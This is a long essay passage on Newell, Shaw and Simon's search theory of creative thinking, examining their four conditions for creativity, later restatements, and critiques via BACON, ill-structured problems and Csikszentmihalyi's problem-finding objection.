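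Finally, a table can give the same answers as a program without reaching them in the same way, and Newell and Simon's theory was about how answers are reached. In 1970 they compared a bare link between problem and answer to knowing that a rabbit will come out of a magician's hat without knowing how it got there. The philosopher Ned Block made a related point in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), where he imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation for an hour by looking up each reply in a stored tree of every sensible conversation of that length. Block argued that the machine would have no intelligence of its own, however good its replies, because the programmers had done all the thinking. Nobody could build such a machine, but the defence can't reject the example for that reason, because it relies on a table that nobody could build either.

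## Four conditions for creative problem solving

By 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon had programs that searched and some evidence that people search in similar ways. For a theory of creativity, they also had to decide which problem solving counts as creative. In *The Processes of Creative Thinking*, their paper for the Colorado symposium, they called problem solving creative "to the extent that" it meets "one or more" of four conditions:

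1. What the thinking produces is new and valuable, whether to the thinker alone or to the thinker's culture.
2. The thinking is unconventional, in that the thinker has to modify or reject ideas accepted until then.
3. The thinking requires high motivation and persistence, whether it goes on for a long time (with or without breaks) or is very intense.
4. The problem was vague and ill-defined at first, so that formulating it was part of the task.

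Anyone can use this list to decide what to call creative, but it doesn't explain how people arrive at creative answers, which the theory of search was supposed to do.

Novelty and value describe the product, and vagueness describes the problem as the thinker first met it. The other two conditions describe the thinking. One of them, motivation and persistence, concerns what the work demands, so an enthusiast who attacks an easy crossword with great passion does not meet it. The web page *twinkle(s) / difference(s)*, which sorts the conditions under product, process, person and problem, is therefore not quite right to put this one under "person". Hayes (1990), in *Cognitive Processes in Creativity*, claimed that creative people differ from others in motivation and not in cognitive ability. That is a theory about who does creative work, and it could be false even if the condition is a good one.

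### One condition or all four

If each condition is either met or not met, there are 16 possible combinations. Only one combination qualifies as creative if all four conditions are required, but 15 do if one condition is enough. The original wording is less permissive than this suggests, because the phrase "to the extent that" allows for degrees. Problem solving that meets one condition may be slightly creative, and problem solving that meets all four is very creative. But the phrase doesn't specify how to compare a quick, unconventional idea with ten years of work along accepted lines.

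Later summaries often drop the opening phrase. In *"What" and "Where" Is Design Creativity*, Liu (1996) listed the four, joined by "and", as conditions that creative problem solving satisfies. De Smedt went further and wrote that a solution "must" be novel and useful, reject previously accepted solutions, result from motivation and persistence, and clarify an originally vague problem. For this wording he cited *Converging on the Divergent* (Cardoso, Veale and Wiggins, 2009), a history of workshops on computational creativity, rather than the original paper.

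De Smedt's version turns a scale into a pass-or-fail test and applies every condition to the solution. This doesn't work well for persistence or vagueness. Two students can hand in identical solutions when one has struggled for a month to understand what the question was and the other has copied the answer. Under the original conditions, their thinking differs in creativity.

He also replaced "ideas" with "solutions", which weakens the condition on unconventional thinking. Any search rejects solutions, because it discards candidates that fail. But an accepted idea may be a belief about which steps are possible, and a solver can discard many candidates without questioning that belief.

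Newell, Shaw and Simon were partly responsible for the reading that all four conditions are necessary together. In the same paper, they summed up creative activity as a special class of problem solving "characterized by novelty, unconventionality, persistence, and difficulty in problem formulation". Anyone who read only that sentence could reasonably take it that way. The formal statement should still take precedence, because they wrote it to state the conditions, and the summary can be read as describing a typical case.

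A smaller change affects the first condition. Liu printed "novelty and value", as in the original, but *twinkle(s) / difference(s)* has "novelty or value". That page took the list from Robert Glass's book *Software Creativity 2.0* and credited it to Newell and Shaw, without Simon. With "or", a correctly added restaurant bill meets the condition because it has value, and a random string of letters almost certainly meets it by being new. If meeting one condition is enough, the bill would count as slightly creative problem solving, and so would nearly any other correct answer.

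### New, useful and surprising

Most psychologists now define creativity by two features, originality and value. Lubart and Thornhill-Miller (2019), in *Creativity: An Overview of the 7C's of Creative Thought*, described it as original thinking that leads to new productions with value in their social context, and contrasted it with routine thinking, which yields common ideas. The first of the four conditions is close to this definition, but Newell, Shaw and Simon also accepted products that were valuable only to the thinker. They also treated the way the thinking proceeded as a reason to call it creative.

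Their phrase "for the thinker or for his culture" also resembles a distinction that the philosopher Margaret Boden later made famous. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) called an idea P-creative (P for psychological) if it is new to the person who has it, even if others have had it before, and H-creative (H for historical) if nobody has had it before. Boden thought that a theory should explain P-creativity, which includes H-creativity. Psychologists can sensibly leave the in-between question of who had an idea first to historians, because the answer makes no difference to what went on in the thinker's head.

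Boden's distinction concerns only novelty, whereas the 1959 phrase also covers value. The two also differ when an idea is new to a culture but old elsewhere in the world, because such an idea is not H-creative. It is unclear whether Newell, Shaw and Simon would have accepted a mixed case, such as a student's rediscovery of a well-known theorem that is new to the student but valuable to everyone.

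Other definitions add surprise. At the same Colorado symposium, Jerome Bruner proposed "effective surprise" as the mark of a creative act. Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, based a three-part definition on the rules for patents, which require an invention to be new, useful and not obvious to specialists. He replaced "not obvious" with "surprising" and proposed multiplying the three ratings instead of adding them.

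Multiplying the ratings gives a very different result from averaging them. If each rating runs from 0 to 1, a new gadget might score 0.9 for novelty, 0.9 for utility and 0.1 for surprise, because any competent engineer could have designed it. The average is about 0.63, but the product is 0.081. If any rating is zero, so is the product. Simonton therefore kept degrees of creativity while making every criterion necessary. Neither the 1959 wording nor De Smedt's summary does both. The "one or more" in the original is closer to addition, where a high score on one condition can make up for a zero on another.

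Newell, Shaw and Simon did not list surprise among their conditions. The closest condition is unconventional thinking, which involves a change in what the thinker accepts. Surprise depends instead on what somebody expected, so a magician's trick can surprise an audience without requiring the magician to give up any idea.

### Some awkward cases

Definitions usually look reasonable until somebody applies them to a case at the edge. These four cases each strain the list in a different place:

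| Case | Novelty and value | Unconventional thinking | Persistence | Vague problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An inventor succeeds by accident after years of failure | yes | perhaps | yes | no |
| A crank spends decades trying to square the circle | no value to anyone else | yes | yes | no |
| A beginner proves "p implies p" by a method just taught in class | for the beginner | no | very little | no |
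| The Logic Theorist proves theorem 2.85 | new, with slight value | no | under five minutes | no |

Charles Goodyear fits the first row. As the story is usually told, he spent years trying to stop rubber from melting in summer, and then in 1839 he let some rubber mixed with sulphur touch a hot stove, and it toughened instead of melting. None of the four conditions distinguishes luck from skill, so the accident does not count against him. That seems right for Goodyear, who was looking for such a result and recognised it. Any long search involves some luck in the order the solver tries things.

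Racter, a program by William Chamberlain, made sentences and poems without any search, by filling grammatical patterns with random words and phrases. One of its lines was "reflections are images of tarnished aspirations". Rowe and Partridge (1993), in *Creativity: A Survey of AI Approaches*, found its writing too bizarre to take seriously at first, then appealing, and before long boring. They concluded that novelty is not enough, and that the reader's mind supplies nearly all the meaning. In the 1957 sense, a problem needs a test for solutions, and Racter had no way to assess what it produced. The four conditions apply only to problem solving, so Racter does not qualify as a creative problem solver.

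The crank who tries to square the circle is harder to exclude. Squaring the circle means constructing, with ruler and compass, a square of the same area as a given circle, which Ferdinand von Lindemann proved impossible in 1882. Somebody who rejects the proof and works on the problem for thirty years is unconventional and persistent, so the work is creative to some extent under the original wording, but hardly anyone would agree. Requiring all four conditions excludes the crank, but it also excludes Goodyear, whose problem was clear from the beginning. Simonton's multiplication works better here because the crank's construction scores zero for utility.

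Cranks and pioneers can look alike for a long time. *Creative Outcome as Implausible Utility* (Tsao, Ting and Johnson, 2019) gives the example of Alfred Wegener, who proposed in 1912 that continents drift. Other scientists initially disbelieved the theory, and it took decades to show how much it could explain. The paper defines a creative outcome as a combination of high utility and surprise at that utility, so the early disbelief is part of what makes the theory creative. But on this definition, nobody could have known in 1912 that it was creative. Wegener died in 1930, long before most geologists accepted the theory, so if value for the culture means value that the culture recognises, his thinking became more creative after his death.

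The first condition mixes claims about thinking with claims about a theory's place in science. This causes trouble whenever a theory is recognized late, because what is natural to say about its place in science would be odd to say about the thinking that produced it.

The beginner's proof, at the other end of the scale, is new to the beginner and worth having, so it meets the first condition just as Einstein's work does. If that condition were a yes-or-no test of creativity, most homework would pass. If creativity is a matter of degree, the proof can count as only slightly creative, because the beginner followed a method from class, worked for a few minutes and had a clearly stated problem. Boden would also call the proof P-creative if the beginner really came up with the idea, and would not object to such a mundane example.

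The proof of theorem 2.85 meets one condition at best. It was new, though of little value to logicians. The program used its ordinary methods and finished quickly, and its programmers gave it the theorem. It did not reject Whitehead and Russell's longer route, because that route was never in its memory. The proof is slightly creative under the original wording, which seems about right, but not creative at all under De Smedt's version.

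The novelty here has to be novelty for the culture. Every proof the program found was new to the program, including those logicians had known for decades. Each was also valuable to it in a weak sense, because it could use the theorem in later proofs. If novelty and value "for the thinker" apply to a program in this way, all 38 of its proofs, including the proof of theorem 2.85, were creative to the same small extent.

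### Busy paths and deep searches

De Smedt thought that the conditions could be represented in a state space, and gave two examples that would be easy to program. Unconventionality could be a constraint that makes the search avoid heavily used paths. Persistence could be how far a depth-first search goes.

Avoiding commonly used paths may well produce unusual results, but it is a poor way to find good ones, since many paths are common because they work. For example, subtracting the same quantity from both sides of an equation is extremely common in algebra, and a student who avoids it on principle will take longer to find the answer or fail to find it.

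Rare paths also lie inside the existing space, whereas rejecting an accepted idea can change the space. Before the theory of continental drift, geologists often explained matching fossils on distant continents by supposing that land bridges had once joined them. A search for rare paths might have led to an unusual land bridge. Wegener gave up the assumption that continents stay where they are, which allowed a different kind of explanation. Boden distinguishes exploring a space from transforming it for much the same reason.

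De Smedt's own program, PERCEPTION, mostly uses busy paths through its network of concepts. To compare two concepts, it takes the three most central properties near each one, meaning those that the most routes pass through. It then gives priority to short connections between the two sets. De Smedt used the program to find an animal to stand for Brussels in an advertising campaign. It had collected the properties "expensive", "great", "green" and "proud" from the web, and it returned a stag, a frog and a toad. One path to the toad ran from "proud" through "confident" and "calm".

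He checked for novelty only afterwards, by counting web pages that mentioned both Brussels and each suggestion:

| Search | Results |
|---|---|
| Brussels and stag | 25,000 |
| Brussels and toad | 26,000 |
| Brussels and frog | 125,000 |
| Brussels and waffles | 1,700,000 |
| Brussels and sprouts | 8,100,000 |

Based on these figures, he thought the frog should probably be dropped because it was too common. He also treated a count of zero as the sign of an H-creative idea, so none of the animals qualified. The count is a rough measure, because a page can mention Brussels and toads without comparing them. But it does test whether the product is novel, which a rule about traffic inside the program cannot do. He found usefulness much harder to assess, and noted that people usually leave the artist's peers to judge it for artistic ideas.

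Search depth is an even looser match for persistence. Depth sometimes matters, as in the river puzzle, where a search can succeed only if it allows at least eleven crossings. But a burglar who tries half a million settings of a three-dial safe is persistent without searching deeply, since each setting is a separate, complete attempt. Total effort, measured in time or in the number of states examined, would be a better match.

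A limit on depth or effort still leaves out the motivation. A programmer sets the limit in advance, whereas a person has to decide repeatedly whether a problem is worth another month. The original condition also allows for interrupted work, and nothing in such a limit corresponds to putting a problem aside and returning to it later with a better idea.

De Smedt did not restate vagueness in terms of search, and it is the hardest of the four conditions to restate that way. A search can begin only after somebody has defined the states, the operators and the goal test, but when a problem is vague, defining them is part of solving it.

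### The argument from search

Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted the conditions to support a larger conclusion, and their argument can be laid out in four lines:

1. Creative thinking is a kind of problem solving.
2. Problem solving is heuristic search.
3. Creative and routine problem solving differ only in degree.
4. Psychology therefore needs no separate theory of creative thinking.

Simon held to this conclusion for the rest of his career. The thesis of his much later paper, *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, is that the scientist is a problem solver. If so, no special theory of discovery is needed.

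**Creative thinking is problem solving.** Some discoveries fit this premise well. Simon, Langley and Bradshaw (1981) gave the example of Neptune. Urbain Leverrier was looking for another planet because it would explain irregularities in the orbits of the known ones, so he knew what he wanted and could tell whether he had found it. They admitted that most scientific problems are less clearly defined. They suggested that Darwin was looking only for some way to order confusing data about living things and fossils. The "problem of combustion" would also have been hard to define just before Antoine Lavoisier worked on it.

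Darwin's case is a serious objection, because the 1957 definition requires a set of possible solutions and a test. If "putting order into the data" counts as a problem, then almost any sustained thinking counts as problem solving. Botelho (2021), in *A Guided Journey through Non-Interactive Automatic Story Generation*, distinguished general problem solving, which starts from a well-defined goal, from creative processes, which start from ill-defined problems that may consist only of some constraints. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, denied that there is any real boundary between the two kinds of problem. Simon, Langley and Bradshaw more cautiously said it was "quite possible" that discovery used no processes different in kind. That is a reasonable working hypothesis, but it is too weak to serve as a premise.

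**Problem solving is heuristic search.** In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a rival mechanism, modelled on evolution, which he called blind variation and selective retention. In-Mind's *Dialectics of Creativity* describes it this way: the mind produces many changing ideas, and occasionally one fits the task. That idea then becomes conscious, and the person experiences this as insight. "Blind" means that the ideas appear without regard to whether they will work.

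Campbell's mechanism is also a form of generate-and-test, but he and Newell, Shaw and Simon disagreed about how much the solver knows when generating candidates. As the example of the clicking safe showed, even a little knowledge can save an enormous amount of searching. That counts heavily against blind variation as a complete account of difficult problem solving. Variation could still be blind in the few steps where no heuristic helps, and those may be the steps that people most want to call creative.

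Newell, Shaw and Simon could have accommodated the point by treating blind generation as search with a very poor heuristic. But they already had to count the algebra student who makes no false starts as searching. If random guessing also counts as search, almost nothing could refute the premise.

Newell, Shaw and Simon held that creative and routine cases differ only in degree, and said that the available data showed no particular differences between the processes of creative and non-creative thinking. There were very few such data in the late 1950s, so not finding a difference was weak evidence that none existed. Lunsky (1963), who reviewed the symposium volume for a medical journal, saw a kinship between everyday creativity and that of a great scientist, but thought that creativity varied "in degree and kind" and that its process made it unique.

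The conditions themselves are a better source of objections. Novelty, value and persistence clearly come in degrees, but more of the same search may never lead someone to reject an accepted idea or reformulate a problem. In the river puzzle, a solver can examine all sixteen states a million times without thinking of a bridge. Even if finding a new operator is a search through a second space, the difference between creative and ordinary problem solving is one of degree only if the same kinds of heuristics work there, and Newell, Shaw and Simon had no program that showed this.

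Botelho reports an argument for the premise from James Hodson, who thinks that no special process produces creative results and that people call a result creative only when they evaluate it afterwards. Hodson showed that a simple reasoning program could produce sentences such as "No time lasts longer than forever". On his view, the same processes usually produce things that nobody finds creative. Botelho adds that Newell, Shaw and Simon's model could pass for a model of problem solving in general, which is what they were claiming.

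Hodson's position is more consistent than Newell, Shaw and Simon's in one respect. If creativity lies entirely in how people judge results, then persistence and vagueness may often accompany it but don't belong in its definition. Newell, Shaw and Simon included both in theirs, which suggests that they too thought some ways of reaching a result were more creative than others.

Even if all three premises are true, it does not quite follow that creative thinking needs no separate theory. All creative thinking might consist of ordinary search processes, and psychologists might still need a theory of which combinations of them produce original work, just as chemists still need chemistry even though every chemical reaction obeys the laws of physics.

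Story-writing programs suggest that creative tasks have requirements of their own. James Meehan's TALE-SPIN, from 1977, gave its characters goals and used an ordinary planner to work out how they would reach them. The story was the record of their efforts. Rowe and Partridge found the stories mostly sensible but rigid, because every one followed from the way the planner set up subgoals. Racter had the opposite fault, with too much flexibility and too little control. Rowe and Partridge argued that a creative program needs both, which requires, among other things, many links between concepts, some tolerance of ambiguity, and several ways of representing the same thing. These can all be described as improvements to a search program, but researchers had to study creative tasks to identify them and could not have done so from the General Problem Solver alone.

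Another gap concerns the words "for his culture" in the first condition. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi argued that creativity depends on a person who produces a variation, a field of people who decide whether to keep it, and a domain of existing knowledge to which they add it. Liu tried to combine this with Simon's account. In his model, the thinker generates ideas and tests them privately, then submits those that pass to the field for a second test. A theory of individual search covers only the private part. It might explain how Wegener arrived at continental drift, but not why geologists rejected it and later changed their minds. Newell, Shaw and Simon could fairly say that the field's response was never their subject, although they did make value to the culture one of the grounds for calling thinking creative.

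Newell, Shaw and Simon also wrote that a theory of creative thinking should specify completely how a mechanism could think creatively, show that such a mechanism would display the familiar accompaniments of creative thought, such as incubation and sudden illumination, and state what all such mechanisms have in common. The Logic Theorist met a small part of this standard. It reproduced the effect of set, when earlier theorems led it into dead ends, but it never put a problem aside and returned to it with a new idea.

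The program's most obvious limitation was that people chose its problems. Liu quotes Newell, Shaw and Simon as acknowledging that "perhaps the real creativity lies in the problem selection". They claimed only that the program had "some power" to select problems, because in working backward from one theorem it could conjecture others and try to prove them. But these were all subproblems of a theorem that somebody had already decided was worth proving.

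## Vague problems and problem finding

Newell, Shaw and Simon counted formulating a vague problem as one mark of creative thinking, but neither the Logic Theorist nor GPS had to do this. Simon later tried to show that search could explain formulation too, but his critics thought formulation was the part of creative work that search leaves out.

### Composing a fugue

In the 1960s the psychologist Walter Reitman made the first extensive study of what he called ill-defined problems. A problem is ill-defined if its statement leaves the goal, the permitted steps or the test for a solution partly open. Reitman called anything that helps define a problem a "constraint", and he called a constraint open if it was not fully specified.

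Reitman's best-known example came from a composer who thought aloud while writing a fugue, a piece in which several voices take up the same theme one after another. At the start, the only real requirement was that the result be a fugue, so the composer had to settle the theme, the length and what would make one fugue better than another. Reitman described the work as a series of expansions. "Fugue" becomes an exposition, a development and a conclusion. The exposition becomes thematic material and countermaterial, and the thematic material becomes a motive and its development. Each expansion adds constraints on later choices. Once there is a theme, for example, the second voice has to fit against it.

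The river puzzle is quite different. All its constraints are there at the start, and nothing the solver does adds another.

### An architect at work

Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, complained that people defined such problems only by what they lacked, much as "UFO" covers any object in the sky that nobody can explain. He collected six requirements that writers had proposed for a well-defined problem (he wrote "well structured") and checked familiar tasks against them:

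| Requirement | Proof in logic | Game of chess | Designing a house |
|---|---|---|---|
| A definite test for solutions | yes, with a proof checker | only in principle | no |
| A problem space that holds every state the solver may consider | only if the solver sticks to well-formed expressions | same reservation | no |
| The same for every move the solver may consider | only if the solver never tries a doubtful inference | same reservation | no |
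| Room in the space for all the knowledge the solver may use | not if the solver borrows ideas from elsewhere | same reservation | no |
| Accurate prediction of what happens in the real world | does not arise | no, because the opponent's replies may be unexpected | no |
| A practicable amount of computation | for single steps, but often not for finding a hard proof | no | no |

Even logic and chess, supposedly the clearest cases of well-defined problems, fit the definition only with reservations. A logician who is stuck may draw up a truth table or take a hint from the proof of another theorem, and neither belongs to the space of expressions that the rules generate. In chess a best move exists in principle, but no player can calculate it, so players and programs rely on estimates and have to revise their view of the game after each reply. Simon concluded that the world hardly ever presents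 well-defined problems. People turn ill-defined problems into well-defined ones when they prepare them for a solver.

Simon then took a vague problem, that of an architect who has to design a house and will not use a standard plan. The client supplies some needs and a budget, which in Simon's account the architect multiplies by 1.5 or 2 before accepting it. The phrase "design a house" reminds the architect of early decisions, such as the lot, the number of storeys and the type of frame. The architect divides the house into a floor plan and a structure, the structure into support, roofing, sheathing and utilities, and the utilities into plumbing, heating and electricity. On reaching the heating, the architect gets the requirements from memory or a handbook. The problem is now well defined, because the system has to keep the rooms at 70°F when it is −5°F outside and the walls lose heat at a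 known rate.

Simon proposed a system with two parts that take turns. One works like GPS on whatever small problem is current. The other detects familiar features in the design so far, retrieves what long-term memory associates with them, and adds new goals, constraints and options to the problem space. The parts take turns because a solver that does one thing at a time can use only a little information at once, so nearly everything an architect knows is irrelevant at any given moment. The problem is well-defined for a few minutes at a time, even though the whole job is ill-defined.

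Simon found the same pattern in Sir Oswyn Murray's 1923 account of how the British Admiralty designed a battleship. The admirals stated the speed, range, guns and armour they wanted. The constructors drew an approximate hull, then called in the engineers, the gunnery department, the torpedo department and others, until about fourteen departments had added their requirements. These specialists supplied the knowledge that a designer working alone would draw from long-term memory.

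The method has drawbacks, as Simon acknowledged. Work on one part can undo another, so a finished house may violate a requirement that the architect met earlier and then forgot. The architect may never think of other requirements. The order of work also affects the result, and an architect who starts with the façade will design a different house from one who starts with the rooms. Simon thought that some differences in style came from this order alone.

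### What the memory has to contain

This account explains much of how people formulate problems. It shows how "design a house" can become a calculation about heat loss without any special mental faculty, and why someone with thirty years' experience reaches that calculation faster than a student.

Simon's account works only if the memory already holds the right constraints and the right features trigger their retrieval. His list of structures an architect might consider includes the geodesic dome because somebody had already invented it. The first person to think of one could not have retrieved it ready-made. The inventor may have built it from other memories by a further search, as Simon could reply, but Simon's paper does not describe that search, which is the part most people would call creative.

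Conflicts between constraints cause a different difficulty. Near the end of the battleship's design, the departments usually found that they could not all have what they wanted within the limits, and a round-table conference chose the compromises that would harm the ship least. Retrieving more requirements would only have made the conflict worse. GPS needs a person to rank the differences in advance, but for the battleship that meant deciding whether speed mattered more than armour, which was much of what had been vague about the problem.

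A client who wants a "welcoming" house presents a similar problem. The architect can recall features such as wide doorways and large windows, but may not learn what the client meant until the client rejects a drawing. Simon allowed for this, since drawings and models feed new information into his system. Whether a design succeeds then depends partly on what the client has in mind, which may change when the client sees the drawing.

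Simon concluded only that there was no reason to suppose ill-defined problems required processes of an unknown kind. He did not claim to have a program that could design houses. He thought earlier programs lacked a very large memory that could keep changing the problem during the work. He and John Hayes had a program that turned a puzzle's English instructions into a description that a solver like GPS could use. This was a modest kind of formulation, because whoever wrote the instructions had already formulated the puzzle.

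He also conceded that people put much of their effort into structuring problems and only a fraction into solving them afterwards. This concession is important because nearly all the evidence for the search theory came from programs and experiments that dealt with solving problems already structured.

### BACON and Kepler's third law

In 1978 Pat Langley, Simon and their colleagues began work on BACON, a series of programs that looked for numerical laws in tables of data. The first version, BACON.1, rediscovered Kepler's third law of planetary motion. Under this law, D³/P² is the same for every planet, where D is the planet's distance from the Sun and P is the time it takes to orbit.

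Three rules are enough for this:

1. If a quantity has the same value in every row, report it as a law.
2. If two quantities rise together, calculate their ratio.
3. If one quantity rises while another falls, calculate their product.

The table described three imaginary planets:

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
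| C | 9 | 27 | 0.333 | 3 | 1 |

Distance (D) and period (P) rise together, so the second rule gives D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the third rule multiplies it by D to give D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the third rule multiplies them to give D³/P². Every value in the last column is 1, so by the first rule the law is that D³/P² is constant.

This is heuristic search of the kind the earlier programs used. A state is the set of columns calculated so far, the operators are multiplication and division, and the goal test is whether a column is constant. Nobody had specified which powers of D and P to try.

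Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, quotes the BACON team's admission that the planetary data "were contrived to fit Kepler's law exactly". A later version, BACON.3, handled figures for the six planets Kepler knew, and accepted a column as constant if its values were close enough. Even so, people had decided that distance and period belonged in the same table, that distance should be measured from the Sun, and that the Earth should have a row like the other planets. Astronomers in Kepler's day were still arguing about the last two.

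Heeffer's second example is more damaging. BACON rediscovered the law of refraction, which describes how light bends when it passes from one substance into another. The law concerns the sines of the angles, and the team instructed BACON.4 to examine the sines. BACON.5 instead received the lengths of two sides of a triangle, whose ratio is the sine. The table Heeffer reprints lists sines of 1.152 and 1.273, although no sine can be greater than 1.

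For centuries the main authority on refraction had been a set of tables in Ptolemy's *Optics*. For light passing from air into water, Ptolemy gave these angles:

| Angle in air | Angle in water | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 8.0° | |
| 20° | 15.5° | 7.5° |
| 30° | 22.5° | 7.0° |
| 40° | 29.0° | 6.5° |
| 50° | 35.0° | 6.0° |

The increases shrink by exactly half a degree each time, up to the last entry at 80°. No experiment would give such tidy results. Heeffer attributes them to an ancient practice of constructing tables from steadily changing differences. The numbers fit a simple quadratic formula exactly, so a good program for finding laws in data would have found the wrong law. Kepler worked from Witelo's medieval version of the table, and blamed Witelo when his own calculations disagreed with it slightly.

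BACON could allow for noise in its table, but it contained no assumptions about how light should behave, so it could not reject the table for a reason like Kepler's. Heeffer accepts that discovery is a kind of problem solving and objects only to treating the search for patterns in data as a general model of discovery. The BACON team's own claim was limited in one respect, since they guessed that finding laws in data might take up 1 to 10 per cent of a scientist's time.

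Simon acknowledged how much depends on first getting suitable data. He compared this to the old recipe for rabbit stew, whose first step is to catch the rabbit.

### Fourteen people and two columns of numbers

BACON's rules could be sufficient for finding Kepler's law and still have little to do with how people would find it. Qin and Simon (1990), in *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, tape-recorded fourteen people as they tried to find a law that summarised a set of numbers. The numbers were the distances and periods of the planets, equivalent to the data Kepler had used, but the experimenters did not label the columns or say where the figures came from. Four of the fourteen found Kepler's law, and a fifth came very close.

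This result is good evidence that getting from the table to the formula requires neither genius nor knowledge of astronomy, even though one of the great astronomers took years to find the law. The step is not trivial, however, since ten people failed to reach the exact law.

The same result can count against BACON as a model of Kepler. If nearly a third of a small group could find the law from two columns of data in a laboratory, that step was probably not what took Kepler so long. He had to work out for himself that he should look for a law, whereas the subjects knew that there was one and that it connected the two columns.

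### Csikszentmihalyi's objection

Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi became interested in problem finding through studies of artists. In the 1960s, he and Jacob Getzels asked art students to choose and arrange some objects and then draw them. According to The MIT Press Reader's *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*, one group treated this as a problem to solve, while the other spent much of the time finding and formulating a visual problem. Judges tended to rate the second group's drawings as more original. The experiment shows only an association, since more original students may simply enjoy handling objects, but it gave psychologists a way to observe and measure problem finding.

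In 1988 Csikszentmihalyi criticised Simon's account in a paper on motivation and creativity, and Liu summarises the criticism in three points. First, Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld had written that formulating a problem is often more important than solving it. Second, Getzels had distinguished problems that somebody presents from those that a person discovers, in which the problem, the method and the solution are all unknown at the start. Third, recognising a solution and proving it to other people may be the hardest part. None of these difficulties arose for BACON, because people had chosen the problem, the variables and the data before the program ran.

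The first two points seem right about BACON, which dealt with one stage of Kepler's work under conditions that Kepler had taken years to create. The third is a weaker objection to a theory of individual thought, for the reasons discussed under Csikszentmihalyi's own model of the person, the field and the domain.

Another paper from 1988, reprinted in Csikszentmihalyi's *The Systems Model of Creativity* (2014), attributes to Simon the view that if two products are indistinguishable and one is creative, the other must be too. The paper's counterexample is a forger who copies a Rembrandt so well that nobody can tell the two paintings apart. Hardly anyone would call the forger as creative as Rembrandt, who introduced something new to painting at a particular moment in its history.

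The comparison with a forger refutes the argument about products, but it understates what BACON did. A forger copies a finished painting, whereas BACON was not given the law. BACON is more like a student answering a hard exam question, who does real work on a problem that somebody else chose and knows has an answer. Rediscovering Kepler's law in the 1970s was obviously not historically new, but Simon's claim was about the process, and the comparison with a forger doesn't show whether BACON's process resembles Kepler's.

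The same paper contains a more awkward case for both men. Csikszentmihalyi follows the sociologist Augustine Brannigan, who thought that Gregor Mendel's experiments of the 1860s became contributions to genetics only around 1900, when William Bateson and other evolutionists were looking for a mechanism to explain why some traits don't blend. Historians usually say instead that Mendel discovered the laws of heredity in the 1860s and that biologists ignored him for about forty years. If Brannigan is right, Mendel supplied the solution and other people found the problem later, so finding a problem isn't always the first stage of a discovery or the work of the person who gets the credit.

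### Surprise and subproblems

Simon replied to the attack the same year. He had already set out his view of problem finding in *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, written in 1987. He counted formulating problems among the ordinary tasks of science, along with designing experiments and inventing instruments, and thought scientists do it by searching a space of problems.

Simon compared problem finding to finding gold. Someone who goes looking for gold already has a problem, but a person gathering wildflowers may notice something shining in the rocks and find a new problem without looking for one. The person has to be able to notice it, and Simon thought that this noticing comes largely from surprise. A scientist, for example, expects one thing, sees another and tries to explain the difference.

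Simon used himself as an example of problem finding. In 1935, as a student at the University of Chicago, he studied how Milwaukee ran its playgrounds. One department maintained the grounds, another supervised the activities, and they often argued over the budget. Economics had taught him that the city should divide the money so that the last dollar would do as much good in one department as in the other. Nobody was trying to do this, and he could not see how anyone could. Each department wanted more for its own side. He began to wonder how people decide when they cannot calculate the best choice. That question led him to the idea that people look for an option that is good enough, and about twenty years later to heuristic search. He wrote in 1987 that he had never needed to find another problem, because this one kept producing subproblems.

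Simon and Deepak Kulkarni had put part of the idea into a program called KEKADA, which simulated the research in which Hans Krebs found how the body makes urea. When an experiment's result differed from what the program predicted, explaining that result became a new goal. KEKADA goes further than BACON in this respect, because nobody had to list those goals beforehand.

Surprise is a plausible source of problems, but it depends on having expectations. People gave KEKADA its expectations, and Simon got his from an economics course. A surprised scientist also has to judge which surprises are worth pursuing, since a faulty instrument can produce as many as a new law of nature. Simon admitted that he hadn't worked out which heuristics KEKADA would need to rediscover his idea. He was also recalling the episode 52 years later, and he knew what it was supposed to illustrate.

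The title of Csikszentmihalyi's rejoinder, *Solving a Problem is Not Finding a New One*, is plainly true as a statement about two tasks. BACON solved problems but did not find new ones. But this difference does not show that finding problems requires a different kind of process, just as the difference between chess and logic does not show that people use different kinds of thinking for them.

The disagreement is about whether a search for problems can have anything like a goal test. A burglar knows when the safe is open, but in 1935 Simon had no test for whether a quarrel over playgrounds would keep him busy for half a century. He could still have had some reason to think it promising, just as a chess player can prefer one position to another without seeing how the game will end. Simon's position holds if such estimates are good enough to guide a search, but if people can recognise a good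 problem only in hindsight, calling the process a search explains little.

Liu tried to settle the matter by treating creativity as one very large ill-defined problem with three parts: finding the problem, finding the heuristics and finding the solution. On this view, the Logic Theorist and BACON deal only with the third. That is a fair description of the programs, but Liu assumes Simon's conclusion that the other two parts are also problem solving, before anyone has shown how to solve them.

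### Motives

Csikszentmihalyi also objected that the programs had no motives. BACON, for example, could not be curious about the planets or tire of them and turn to something else. People can attend to very little at once, and what they attend to depends on what they care about. He thought a theory of discovery had to explain this as well as the reasoning.

Simon had written about motivation as early as 1967, in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*. He started from the fact that people have many needs but can do only one thing at a time. Such a system needs a way to choose a goal, to stop when the result is good enough, and to interrupt what it is doing if something urgent happens. He treated emotion largely as the mechanism for interruption. His theory covers what motives do but not how they feel. If motives matter to discovery only because they direct effort, a program could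 use a list of priorities instead.

Simon's own history suggests there is more to explain. Perhaps as early as 1936, he read about odd regularities in word counts. The second most common word in a book occurs about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and so on. About half of the different words in a book occur only once, a sixth occur twice and a twelfth three times. The populations of American cities follow a similar pattern. In 1954 he found a formula for the word counts and a process that would produce them. The fractions 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12 are 1/(1 × 2), 1/(2 × 3) and 1/(3 × 4), which is the sort of pattern BACON might search for.

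BACON does not explain the eighteen years in between. Simon described the data as an itch that he scratched occasionally while he was busy with other things, and he could not remember how much he had thought about the data. His memory of how he found the formula was also sketchy, though he could reconstruct a few steps. He said much less about why he kept coming back to a question nobody had asked him to answer.

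### A program that chose its own tasks

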